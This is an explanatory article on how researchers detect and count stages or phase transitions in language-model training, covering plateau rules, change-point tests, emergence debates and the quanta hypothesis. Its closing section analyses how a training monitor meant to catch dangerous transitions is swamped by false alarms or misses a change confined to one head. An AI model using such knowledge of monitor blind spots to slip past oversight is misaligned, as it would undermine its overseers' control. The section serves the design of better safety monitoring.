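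The directions changed gradually. At the earliest checkpoint where the method worked, their cosine similarity to the final directions was about 0.3, or an angle of more than 70 degrees. The similarity then rose steadily, with the largest changes early on. The apparent onset may also come from the method, which works only once a model can write coherent stories. Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that a direction could exist before then. They found qualitatively similar results in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data.

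### What the public checkpoints leave out

If a model's first public checkpoint came after these onsets, every persona would seem to have been there from the beginning. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues had a similar problem with OLMo-3. They could see its word forms improve and level off, but not when the improvement began, because the developers had not released the checkpoints from around that time. In Pythia, the same improvement began before about 100 million tokens. Features in the small Pythia models also change fastest during this early period, so feature counts for larger models are likely to be too low if they start from late checkpoints.

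The computation required is another limit. Li and colleagues stopped at 12 billion parameters for this reason, and Bayazit and colleagues expect difficulty comparing many checkpoints of models with more than 7 billion. Neither limit shows whether larger models have more phases or features.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe OLMo-3 as the most recent and capable open base model with public pretraining checkpoints. Many developers of other open models release only the final parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release even the final parameters of their flagship models, so outside researchers cannot apply any of these counting rules to those models.

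## How the definition of a stage changes the count

The number of stages researchers report depends partly on their counting rule, even when they have every checkpoint they need. Most of the rules so far follow a formula, but researchers can also draw boundaries by eye, which may add stages that a formula would leave out.

### Boundaries drawn by eye

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The heads attend to the next larger number in the list and copy it to the output.

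The researchers tracked the loss, the LLC and the circuit rank, which adds up the ranks of the matrices that determine where each head attends and what it copies. They also drew heat maps of these matrices. They describe three stages:

- **Initial learning.** For about the first hundred steps, the loss fell steeply and the LLC rose.
- **Head overlap.** The loss and LLC were fairly flat, and the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers.
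- **Vocabulary splitting.** The heads divided the numbers between them, and the circuit rank and LLC fell.

Neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were about 2.2 apart on average in a second dataset, and 4.7 in the first. The model trained on the second dataset went through a fourth stage, copy suppression, which began when the LLC reached a minimum. In this stage, one head copied numbers from the whole range, while the other partly counteracted this copying.

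Urdshals and Urdshals chose stage boundaries by looking for several changes at once, in the slopes of the curves and in the heat maps. They say that placing boundaries only at minima and maxima would remove the head-overlap stage. The count would then fall from three to two on the first dataset and from four to three on the second.

The heat maps show a difference between overlapping and separate ranges, so the extra stage describes something real about the network. But someone else could reasonably have drawn more boundaries. On the second dataset, for example, one head's range kept shrinking throughout the vocabulary-splitting stage. The overlap stage also disappeared when the researchers removed layer normalisation and kept weight decay.

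### The rules compared

| Rule | Quantity measured | Where a boundary falls | What fixes the number | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateaus | LLC of a two-layer language model (Hoogland and colleagues) | Where the size of the slope has a local minimum below a tolerance | Tolerance, smoothing, time axis and checkpoint interval | Five stages |
| Turning points | Effective rank of activity in Pythia and OLMo-2 | Where the curve changes direction | The researchers' judgement of which reversals matter | Three phases |
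| Change-point test with a penalty | Ignition index of two Pythia models (Rahbar) | Where a split improves the fit by more than the penalty | Penalty and minimum segment length | One change point, or none |
| CUSUM | Preference for grammatical sentences in 67 tests (Manna and colleagues) | Where the averages before and after differ most | The formula, which gives one point per curve | 67 change points |
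| HMM with BIC | 14 weight statistics in modular addition | Where the assigned state changes | BIC | Six states |
| HMM with a fixed number | The same kind of statistics in Pythia | Where the assigned state changes | The researchers | Five states |
| Greatest acceleration | Attention structure and grammar score in BERT | Where the curve bends upwards most sharply | The number of curves | Two breakthroughs |
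| By eye | Loss, LLC, circuit rank and heat maps in list sorting (Urdshals and Urdshals) | Where several of these visibly change | The researchers' judgement | Three or four stages |

The methods fixed or limited some of these totals in advance. CUSUM and the acceleration formula always give one point per curve, so only the date of that point is informative. Manna and colleagues also used a segmentation method that can find several changes, but they took the first one detected as the date of separation, which limits the count to one per test. Rahbar required at least three checkpoints per segment, so a series of 19 checkpoints could have had at most five change points.

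The penalty in a change-point test can also determine the count. The simplest version measures a segment's error as the sum of squared distances from the segment's average, then chooses the segments that minimize the total error plus a fixed penalty for each extra segment. Suppose a quantity rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over 20 checkpoints. The total error is 1.84 with one segment, 0.46 with two, 0.20 with three and 0.11 with four. A penalty of 1 gives one change point, a penalty of 0.1 gives two and a penalty of 0.05 gives three, although the slope of the line never changes.

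### Four settings that can change the number of plateaus

Hoogland and colleagues list four choices that affect their stage boundaries: the interval between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether the slope is taken in linear or logarithmic time, and the tolerance. Once these are fixed, a program can find the stages without further human judgement, which makes the result reproducible. Other settings could give a different result.

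At a peak or trough, the slope changes sign and passes through zero. Where a rise only slows down, the slope may never reach zero, so researchers must choose a tolerance, which is the largest slope size that still counts as zero. Suppose the size of a curve's slope has local minima of 0 (at a sign change), 0.04, 0.09 and 0.20. At a tolerance of 0.01, only the first is a stage boundary, so the curve has two stages. It has three stages at 0.05, four at 0.10 and five at 0.25. Reporting the count over a range of tolerances would show how much it depends on this choice.

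Too much smoothing removes real pauses. If a curve rises steadily, pauses for 500 steps and then rises again at the same rate, its average slope over any 2,000 steps is at least three quarters of the usual value, so the pause leaves no boundary. Too little smoothing turns noise into boundaries. On a flat stretch of 100 checkpoints with independent noise at each one, about 65 would be turning points, meaning they are higher or lower than both their neighbours.

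**Time axis.** Hoogland and colleagues use logarithmic time because the LLC, like the loss, changes less as training goes on. The slope in logarithmic time is the ordinary slope multiplied by the number of steps so far. A slope of exactly zero stays zero on either axis, but a slowdown can appear on one and not on the other, as in these two invented curves:

| | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 | Step 4,000 |
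|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A, slope per 1,000 steps | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Curve A, slope in logarithmic time | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Curve B, slope per 1,000 steps | 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Curve B, slope in logarithmic time | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Curve A slows down and speeds up again only when plotted against linear time, and curve B does so only when plotted against logarithmic time. With a tolerance of 5, each curve has a boundary at step 2,000 on only one of the two time axes.

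**Checkpoint interval.** Using fewer checkpoints can hide stage boundaries. Suppose seven evenly spaced checkpoints give values of 10, 20, 30, 27, 24, 34 and 44. The curve rises, falls and rises again, so it has three stages. Keeping only the first, fourth and seventh checkpoints leaves 10, 27 and 44, which lie on a straight line, so the count drops to one.

Removing checkpoints can also merge boundaries. For example, the values 0, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 30 contain two pauses, which separate three stages. Removing the third and fourth checkpoints leaves 0, 10, 20 and 30, with a longer time between the 10 and the 20. The curve then seems to slow down only once, and if the tolerance is high enough to count this slowdown as a pause, there are two stages.

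*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracks Pythia-160M's accuracy at identifying indirect objects, a task in which the model must choose between two names to complete a sentence. Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, accuracy fell below chance and then recovered, while the loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.80. A study with checkpoints only at those two steps would have missed the reversal.

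The choice of which quantity to measure can matter as much as these four settings. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Its LLC curve had four boundaries, at about 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000 steps, which divided training into five stages. When they instead measured the curvature of the loss with the Hessian, they could detect only one of the four boundaries, which would leave two stages.

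### Whether the score creates the jump

Choosing a different score for the same answers can also create or remove a transition. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. They assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly with model size N, as (N/c)^α with α negative. The probability of a correct token is then

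p = exp(−(N/c)^α).

If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, the probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right is p^L, and the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.95, the share of perfect ten-token answers goes from about 0.1% to 3% and then jumps to 60%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 5 to 3 to 0.5.

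Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with four sizes of GPT-3. Accuracy on longer answers jumped with model size, but a score based on the number of token errors improved smoothly. A larger set of test questions showed that even the smaller models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92 per cent of the sudden abilities that other researchers had identified by hand. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models had seemed to improve suddenly, the jumps disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

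These experiments compare models of different sizes, so they do not directly test changes during training. But the same mathematics applies to training, because the probability of a correct token can also rise smoothly from one checkpoint to the next, so any stage boundary based on exact answers could be an artefact of the scoring method.

Several replies argue that some sudden changes still appear when performance is measured with a smoother score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examines intermediate checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, two multiple-choice tests. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This is evidence of a threshold but not necessarily of a jump, because a score can stay flat and then rise at a steady rate, without any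 short period of rapid change.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) makes the test stricter by scoring each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens. This score changes continuously whenever the token losses do. In models trained to add numbers, results on longer sums still fell into two clusters. This makes a thresholding artefact less likely, but it does not show how quickly any one model went from poor to good performance during training.

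*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* comes closer to answering this question because it tracks training across checkpoints. For most of the grammatical phenomena it tests, the gap in log-likelihood between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences generally grew over the same interval as accuracy. The improvement was therefore more than an effect of scoring each answer as right or wrong, although it could still have been gradual.

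Large collections of models also provide evidence against sudden changes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Sun and Wang analysed two sets of models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But the models came from many developers, so sudden changes at different points could average out to a smooth trend.

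A continuous score can also exaggerate a change, so using one is not enough to settle the dispute. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer rise in a straight line from −6 to 6 over some period of training. In the middle third of this period, the probability climbs from 12 to 88 per cent, so a plot of probability has an S-shaped jump. The loss, −log p, falls almost steadily at first and then levels off near zero. The same process therefore shows no transition in log-odds, one in probability, and a bend in loss.

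### One transition because several measures agree

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, from November 2025, answers Schaeffer and colleagues by combining several continuous measures. Hong and Hong trained a 3.6-million-parameter model, with five random seeds, to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. At each checkpoint, they generated 30,000 characters and marked each word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

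The researchers report that several measures changed around steps 230 to 250, while the loss fell smoothly. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different incorrect words peaked near step 250 and then collapsed. Two statistics that describe how regularly correct words occur also changed sharply. Because these changes came close together, they count one transition between two regimes.

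Counting related changes once is sensible, but the measures are less independent than the paper claims because they all come from the same generated text. By default, the model always chose the most probable next character. If only two characters are possible and the probability of one rises smoothly from 49 to 51 per cent, the output switches to that character at once. A statistic computed from this text can therefore jump while the model's probabilities change smoothly, even if the statistic itself is continuous.

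Two of the changes are also linked arithmetically. Hong and Hong divided the text into windows of 21 words and computed the index of dispersion, which is the variance of the number of correct words per window divided by its average. A value of 1 is typical of random, independent events, and a lower value indicates more regular spacing. But if each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the index is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the index for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the index for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

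This closely resembles the reversal that the paper treats as a sign of reorganisation, but an increase in correct words is enough to produce it. That increase doesn't explain the brief, sharp changes around steps 230 to 250, so a real transition may still have occurred. However, the two curves must move in opposite directions, so they should not count as two separate confirmations.

The timings also agree less closely than the summary suggests. The number of different correct words grew fastest between steps 250 and 400. The paper describes step 300 as approaching the transition in one place and puts step 350 within it in another. The five seeds are useful evidence of repeatability, but the study covers one architecture and one small dataset, and it does not connect the changes in the text to changes inside the network.

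### Tests for a proposed stage

A real stage should recur when researchers repeat training with new starting weights and batches. Hoogland and colleagues found stages LM1 to LM4 in all five runs of their language model. Their rule divided LM5 further in three of the runs, so the number of stages varied even under a fixed rule. They had already seen signs of further divisions in their main run but drew no conclusion because the LLC estimates were noisy late in training. Wang and colleagues later found runs without LM3, so even the earlier stages may not be universal.

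Boundaries must recur at similar times across runs, as well as in the same number, because some rules find a boundary in every run. If three runs of 30,000 steps each had a boundary at a random step, all three boundaries would fall within 1,000 steps of each other only about once in 300 attempts. Closer agreement than expected by chance would rule out independent noise as the explanation, but a shared learning-rate schedule could still cause it.

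The best evidence for a stage boundary is agreement between measures that could have disagreed, such as when an LLC boundary coincides with changes in attention and in the model's predictions. Hoogland and colleagues found changes of this kind for the first four stages of both their models, but no significant changes in either model's fifth stage. The fifth stage may contain changes they did not measure, or it may be only the training that remained after the last boundary.

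Even related measures can put a stage boundary at different points in training. When Urdshals and Urdshals removed layer normalisation from the list-sorting model, the circuit rank fell sharply while accuracy was only 20 per cent. The LLC began to fall later, when the heads divided the numbers between them. A boundary based on circuit rank would therefore have marked a simplification before the model could sort well.

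Researchers can use simulated data to test how many boundaries a rule finds when there are none. They would fit a smooth curve without pauses to the measurements, add noise like that in the real data, and apply the full counting rule to perhaps 1,000 such simulations. If the rule found four boundaries in the real curve and at least four in 300 of the simulations, the count would be weak evidence of stages. If only five simulations had that many, noise would be unlikely to explain the count.

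The simulations would need the same checkpoints, smoothing and tolerance as the original analysis, along with a realistic pattern of noise. Hoogland and colleagues, for instance, reused the same sequence of random changes when they estimated the LLC at each checkpoint, which made the curve smoother. Errors at neighbouring checkpoints may therefore be correlated, and independent noise could make the simulations too jagged.

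**Intervention.** Researchers can also change the network or its training and check whether the effect differs between the proposed stages. To test the boundary between LM1 and LM2, Hoogland and colleagues removed information about each token's position from the model's input. This barely changed the loss before the boundary at step 900, but increasingly raised it afterwards. The model had begun to use positions, so this boundary marks a change in how it makes predictions.

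Urdshals and Urdshals took a list-sorting model that had reached vocabulary splitting and trained it further on the second dataset, whose numbers were closer together. The model moved to copy suppression. When they trained a copy-suppressing model on the first dataset, it did not return to vocabulary splitting. The two states therefore respond differently to new data, which supports treating them as separate stages. But the model moved towards copy suppression gradually, with one head's range shrinking before the head changed roles, so two stages can be distinct without a sudden transition between them.

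## How the count changes with model size and with the number of parts measured

A larger network might learn more things, each with its own transition. It also has more layers and attention heads, so a researcher who measures each one separately will find more turning points even if the network learns nothing extra. These two effects are easy to confuse because both make the count rise with size.

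### More curves to watch

The Pythia models are useful for separating the two effects because every size was trained on the same data in the same order. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, list the layers and the heads per layer, and multiplying them gives the total number of heads:

| Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 | 8 | 48 |
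| 160 million | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| 410 million | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| 1.0 billion | 16 | 8 | 128 |
| 1.4 billion | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| 2.8 billion | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 6.9 billion | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 12 billion | 36 | 40 | 1,440 |

The largest model has about 170 times as many parameters as the smallest, but only 30 times as many heads and six times as many layers. If one event makes the curve of every head turn once, counting by head gives 48 transitions in the smallest model and 1,440 in the largest. Counting by layer gives 6 and 36, and using a single curve for the whole network gives 1 in both.

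A model with more parameters does not always have more attention heads. The model with 1.0 billion parameters has a third as many heads as the one with 410 million, though each head is larger. Counting stages or transitions head by head could therefore give a lower total for a larger model.

### Transitions that only some sizes go through

There is little direct evidence on whether model size changes the number of events, and it is mixed. Biderman and colleagues report a "phase change" after 65,000 steps, when models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to answer questions more accurately if the key terms were common in the training data. This link was absent at earlier checkpoints and largely absent in smaller models. This looks like an extra transition in the larger models, although the smaller ones may have answered too few questions correctly for a link to show.

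In the PolyPythias runs, the smaller models went through an extra change. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on their tests dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million parameters, with the largest drops in the smallest models. Earlier work attributes such late drops to internal representations with too few dimensions for the output the model has to produce.

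### The quanta hypothesis

The quantisation model, which treats a smooth loss as the sum of many small, sudden drops, makes a more definite prediction about size. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, conjecture that predicting text depends on a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. They also assume that frequency of use falls as a power law, so that the k-th skill is needed for a share

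p_k = k^(−(1+α)) / ζ(1+α)

of all predictions. The constant ζ(1+α) makes the shares add up to 1.

To get from skills to loss, suppose that each prediction needs exactly one skill, and that its loss is b without the skill and a with it. After a network has learned the first n skills, its average loss is a plus (b − a) times the share of predictions whose skill is still missing. Approximating that share with an integral gives

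L ≈ a + (b − a) n^(−α) / (α ζ(1+α)).

The reducible loss, L − a, is therefore proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, C, a network with N parameters can hold about N/C skills, so its reducible loss is also proportional to N^(−α).

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 on Pythia models. Under the theory, a model with ten times as many parameters learns ten times as many skills, but its reducible loss is only 17 per cent lower, because 10^(−0.083) is about 0.83. Halving the reducible loss would take about 4,200 times as many skills. With this exponent, a network that had learned 1,000 skills would lack the necessary skill for 54 per cent of predictions, and one that had learned a million would lack it for 30 per cent.

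The theory also predicts how many skills a network learns as training goes on. If the number of steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, then the number of skills learned after S steps is proportional to S^(1/(1+α)), as long as the network has room for them. With α = 0.083, doubling the length of training gives 90 per cent more skills. The network would learn only 1.4 per cent of its skills in the first 1 per cent of training, whereas researchers who tracked learned features found an early burst. This does not refute the hypothesis, because features and skills are different units and their counts are not interchangeable.

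A larger model learns more skills only while the number of parameters is the limit. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the hypothesis to training that repeats a fixed collection of text. Repeating text supplies no new rare skills, so the number of skills learned depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of unique text. A much larger model trained on the same small collection might therefore go through few extra transitions.

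### Evidence from artificial tasks and language models

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on 500 artificial tasks. In each, the network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Some tasks appeared much more often than others, following a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss across tasks fell smoothly. Wider networks learned more of the tasks, roughly in order of frequency. In this setting, larger networks undergo more transitions, which the researchers could count because they had built the tasks.

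"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" had no list of language skills to check, so it measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. It fitted a power law for how loss falls with model size, with an exponent of 0.083, to the six smallest models and left out the largest because it departed from the trend.

They then looked for skills in the smallest model. For each of 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, they computed the gradient, which measures how each weight affects the loss on that token. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that the model used the same mechanism to predict them. Many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continued a numbered sequence.

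If the groups correspond to skills, their sizes should fall with rank as a power law with a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty that the researchers put at 0.2 or more. This is compatible with the prediction, but the test is weak because slopes from −1.04 to −1.44 correspond to values of α from 0.04 to 0.44, and ten times as many skills would reduce the loss by 9 per cent at the low end and 64 per cent at the high end. The researchers also chose the number of groups, and tried many values, so the method doesn't measure how many skills the model has. Finding a group of tokens in a finished model also doesn't show that the model learned to predict them suddenly.

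### Tokens that need several skills

Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens across model sizes. For some tokens the loss fell sharply at one size, but for most it fell at several sizes. They call the first kind of token monogenic, after traits controlled by one gene, and the second polygenic. On their account, predicting a polygenic token draws on several skills, and which of these a model has depends on its size.

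The hypothesis is hard to test because it can explain a sharp curve as one skill and a smooth curve as many. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth process might explain the gradual curves more simply, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also trained only one model of each size, so some sharp drops could be noise. Kangaslahti and colleagues designed POLCA partly to deal with polygenic tokens, which depend on several skills, but some of the hidden breakthroughs it finds could also be noise.

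Tasks with known parts show how needing several skills per task can affect the count. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 32 tasks that each combined two odd-or-even judgements, one specific to the task and one shared by all 32. The answer was 0 only if both judgements were 1. Guessing from the overall frequency of the answers gives a loss of 0.81 bits. Knowing one judgement settles the answer half the time and leaves a loss of 0.5 bits.

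In the highlighted task, the loss levelled off near 0.5 bits after the network learned the private judgement, then fell sharply when it learned the shared one. If all the tasks behaved this way, their curves would contain 64 drops, although the network had learned only 33 skills. Each additional task that used the shared judgement would add two drops but only one new skill.

### Skills that depend on each other

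In the original hypothesis, skills are independent, and only their frequency determines the order in which they are learned. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises this for leaving out how skills build on one another. Michaud and colleagues had raised the same concern, and Michaud's later work, *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), supports it. In that paper's artificial task, a network sometimes had to train on broad data to learn one narrow skill, because that data taught it the simpler skills it needed first.

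Minniti and colleagues therefore revise the ordering rule so that a network next learns the accessible skill with the highest ratio of demand to conditional complexity. Conditional complexity is how hard a skill is to learn given the skills the network has already learned. For example, computing x⁸ is difficult to learn from scratch but easier for a network that can already square a number, because it only has to square three times.

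The data can change which skills the network acquires, even when the tasks stay the same. Minniti and colleagues used pairs of tasks in which the answer to a "child" task could be built from the answer to its "parent". When they asked for the child 1.1 times as often as the parent, the network learned the parents first. When they asked for it five times as often, the network learned most of the children first, apparently by a direct shortcut. We therefore can't tell which transitions a model went through just from the tasks it can do.

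Their revision also drops the assumption that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. If the k-th skill takes up a number proportional to k^δ, then a model with N parameters holds a number of skills proportional to N^(1/(1+δ)), and its reducible loss falls as N^(−α/(1+δ)). With α = 0.083 and δ = 0, ten times the parameters give ten times the skills. With α = 0.166 and δ = 1, they give only 3.2 times the skills, but the loss scales with the same exponent, −0.083, in both cases. So even if the quanta hypothesis is correct, the measured exponent doesn't determine how fast the number of transitions grows with model size.

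Minniti and colleagues tested the equal-cost case with networks of ten widths and three settings of α. Their fitted exponents were within 6 per cent of the predicted ones. But they built the power law into the tasks and have not tested the theory on natural language, so the result confirms the derivation and leaves open whether language has the same structure.

One study tried to recover skills from a small transformer that learned to write numbers in words, such as writing 346 as "three hundred forty six". The method kept adding units until the next one explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in a layer, which gave 13 units. A finer breakdown of the same training run had 22.

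### The same power law without separate jumps

Other theories predict similar scaling laws with less distinct transitions, or none. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) uses percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies how random links join points into clusters. The theory gives either many clusters whose sizes follow a power law or one dominant connected surface, depending on how densely the data points are linked. The clusters act as quanta, which gives a reason for the power law that Michaud and colleagues assumed. But the paper suggests that networks learn the quanta gradually and in parallel.

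When one surface dominates the data, the network has no separate clusters to learn. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* describes learning in this case as approximating a function on the surface, which becomes more accurate as the network grows. The loss still follows a power law, so a power law is not evidence of countable transitions.

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) proposes that a network learns in stages because the weights it needs for frequent skills change much faster than those it needs for rare ones. This would separate the skills' learning periods more. The explanation is plausible when frequencies differ widely, but at α = 0.083 the network needs the 100th skill only about 1 per cent more often than the 101st. Unless something else separates them, their learning periods should overlap, like those of the later modes of a deep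 linear network when the modes' strengths follow a power law.

### How whole-network counts can stay small

Researchers who measure a whole network report few stages at every model size they have studied. Measurements of effective rank show three phases in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The formation of induction heads produces one bump in the loss, at a point in training that depends little on model size. The five states of the PolyPythias runs are weaker evidence, because the researchers fixed that number in advance.

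We would expect small counts like these even if the quanta hypothesis is right and larger models learn many more skills. Suppose that each skill lowers the loss by 4 on the tokens that need it, and that a drop in the average loss must be at least 0.02 to stand out from noise. With α = 0.083, the most common skill lowers the average by about 0.32, the tenth by 0.026 and the thousandth by 0.0002. Only the 12 most common skills produce a visible drop. A network that learns a million skills would have the same number of visible drops as one that learns 1,000, because the extra skills are all rarer.

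Summaries of a network's weights or activity can miss rare skills in the same way, and the large changes they detect may well be common to all sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues cite work by Tigges and others, who saw induction heads, successor heads, copy-suppression heads and other circuits form in Pythia models between about 2 and 10 billion tokens into training, whatever the model's size. A larger model may have more heads of each kind, but this would add more curves, not necessarily new kinds of event.

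### What a direct comparison would need

No study appears to have applied one counting rule to the components of models across a wide range of sizes. Xu applied the same thresholds to three models, but all three use about a billion parameters per token. Wang and colleagues did not count turning points.

The Pythia family includes pairs of models that differ in size but have the same number of layers and heads. The models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters both have 24 layers and 384 heads, and the models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also match. If the number of turning points depended mainly on the number of curves measured, the 410-million and 1.4-billion models should have similar totals. If the larger model had learned more skills, the curve for each of its heads might have more turning points. It could have learned up to 3.4 times as many under the version of the quanta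 hypothesis in which every skill takes the same number of parameters. The 1.0-billion-parameter model is a useful contrast because it has more parameters than the 410-million one but far fewer heads.

Turning points that coincide across heads would need to count as one event. Even then, a head may not be the right unit. *On the creation of narrow AI* reports that skills are often not confined to a particular set of components, so one skill could bend many curves slightly without producing a clear turn in any of them. Ruling out chance differences would also require repeated runs, but the PolyPythias seeds only cover models up to 410 million parameters. For each larger size, Biderman and colleagues released two runs, one on the full data and one on the data with near-duplicate documents removed.

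## How many alarms a training monitor would raise

Nobody has counted transitions head by head in a large model, so any estimate of how many alarms a monitor would raise must use assumed numbers. A worked example still shows which assumptions matter most and why better statistics can solve only part of the problem.

### A worked example

Suppose a monitor follows 384 attention heads, as many as the 410-million-parameter Pythia has. It tests every head for an unusual change at each of 154 checkpoints, and each test has a 0.1 per cent chance of responding to noise alone. The run also contains 50 benign transitions and one dangerous one, and each of these raises one alarm with a probability of 0.9. On average, the run then produces:

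- 384 × 154 × 0.001 ≈ 59 noise alarms
- 50 × 0.9 = 45 alarms from benign transitions
- 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 alarms from the dangerous transition

A run therefore produces about 104 background alarms, and only 0.9 per cent of all alarms concern the dangerous transition. The figure of 50 benign transitions is a guess. The example also assumes one alarm per transition, although several heads often register the same change.

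Some runs probably contain no dangerous transition. If only one run in 100 contains one, a team would have to investigate about 11,600 alarms for each one that mattered. A monitor can therefore catch 90 per cent of dangerous transitions and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds an alarm. In ordinary experiments, too, a positive result is more likely to be false when real effects are rare. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* gives an example in which a positive result has a 26 per cent chance of being false if the effect had a 50 per cent chance of being real beforehand, and a 76 per cent chance of being false if the effect had only a 10 per cent chance of being real.

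### Stricter thresholds

The simplest correction for running many tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any noise alarm during the run below 5 per cent, each of the monitor's 59,136 tests would have an error rate of 0.05/59,136, or less than one in a million. The expected number of noise alarms would fall from 59 to 0.05.

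But a stricter threshold also misses more real changes. If the noise follows a bell curve and all the transitions are the same size, the chance of detecting each one falls from 90 to 34 per cent. The monitor then raises, on average, about 17 alarms for benign transitions and 0.34 for the dangerous one, so 2 per cent of alarms concern the dangerous transition. No threshold can do better, because only one of the run's 51 real changes is dangerous and the test cannot distinguish it from the others.

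False-discovery-rate control is less strict. It limits the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of the chance of having any. In the most common version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, each test produces a p-value, which is the probability that noise alone would give a result at least as extreme. With m tests and an acceptable false share q, the procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
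2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m.
3. Raise an alarm for the k smallest p-values.

With q set to 10 per cent, the monitor in the example would raise about 40 alarms, four of them caused by noise. It would detect 71 per cent of the real changes, many more than it would with the Bonferroni correction. However, the procedure counts a benign transition as a true discovery, so about 98 per cent of the alarms would be harmless. The procedure also needs all the p-values at once. A live monitor has to decide at each checkpoint, so it would need an online version that sets each threshold from the results so far.

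### Fewer noise alarms, longer delays

Instead of treating each checkpoint separately, a monitor can add up small deviations over time. The CUSUM method that Manna and colleagues used searched a finished series for its best split. The live version of CUSUM keeps a running total for each head:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k).

Here z_t is the difference between the measured and expected values at checkpoint t, in standard deviations. The allowance k, often 0.5, stops ordinary fluctuations from building up. The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold h.

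Statisticians describe such a test by its average run length, the average number of checkpoints until an alarm, which should be long when nothing has changed. With k = 0.5, h = 5 and independent, bell-shaped noise, it is then about 930 checkpoints. That is six times the length of a Pythia run, but testing 384 heads separately would still produce about 60 false alarms per run.

Reducing this to one noise alarm per run would require an average run length of about 59,000 checkpoints for each head, and therefore a threshold of about 9.1. The average delay in detecting a lasting shift of one standard deviation would then grow from about 10 checkpoints to 19. For most of a Pythia run, 19 checkpoints cover 19,000 steps, or 13 per cent of training. Larger shifts would trigger the alarm sooner, but the delay may be too long for a monitor meant to stop training before a dangerous ability has fully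 developed.

### When heads share the same noise

The average is 59 noise alarms per run whether or not the heads' errors are independent, but independence affects how the alarms are spread between runs. With independent errors, nearly every run would have between 44 and 74 noise alarms. If the errors were identical in all the heads, 86 per cent of runs would have none, and in the rest a single fluctuation would set off alarms for all 384 heads at once.

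Real heads fall between these extremes. They learn from the same batches, and researchers usually measure them on the same text, so an unusual batch or a poor sample of test text can affect many heads at once. The figure for independent tests is therefore a misleading forecast for any one run. It is also a poor guide to how much investigation the alarms would require, because one investigation might explain hundreds of simultaneous alarms.

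Correlation also makes the Bonferroni correction needlessly strict. If all the heads moved together, there would effectively be only 154 tests, and dividing the significance level by 59,136 would reduce sensitivity with no benefit. Simulated runs in which the heads share realistic noise, or repeated training runs in which nothing dangerous forms, would give a better estimate.

### One curve for the whole network

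Monitoring a single whole-network curve avoids most of these alarms. With one test per checkpoint, the expected number of false alarms from noise is 0.15. If the curve has five benign transitions and one dangerous one, and the monitor detects each with probability 0.9, about 16 per cent of the alarms are for the dangerous one.

That figure assumes that the dangerous change is large enough to affect the whole curve. If the curve is instead an average over 384 heads with independent noise, and only one head changes, averaging cuts the noise by a factor of about 20 (the square root of 384) but the change by a factor of 384. The monitor would then detect the change only 0.2 per cent of the time, while a test on the head itself would detect it 90 per cent of the time.

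| Monitor | Noise alarms per run | Benign alarms | Dangerous transitions detected | Share of alarms that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 heads, 0.1% error rate | 59 | 45 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
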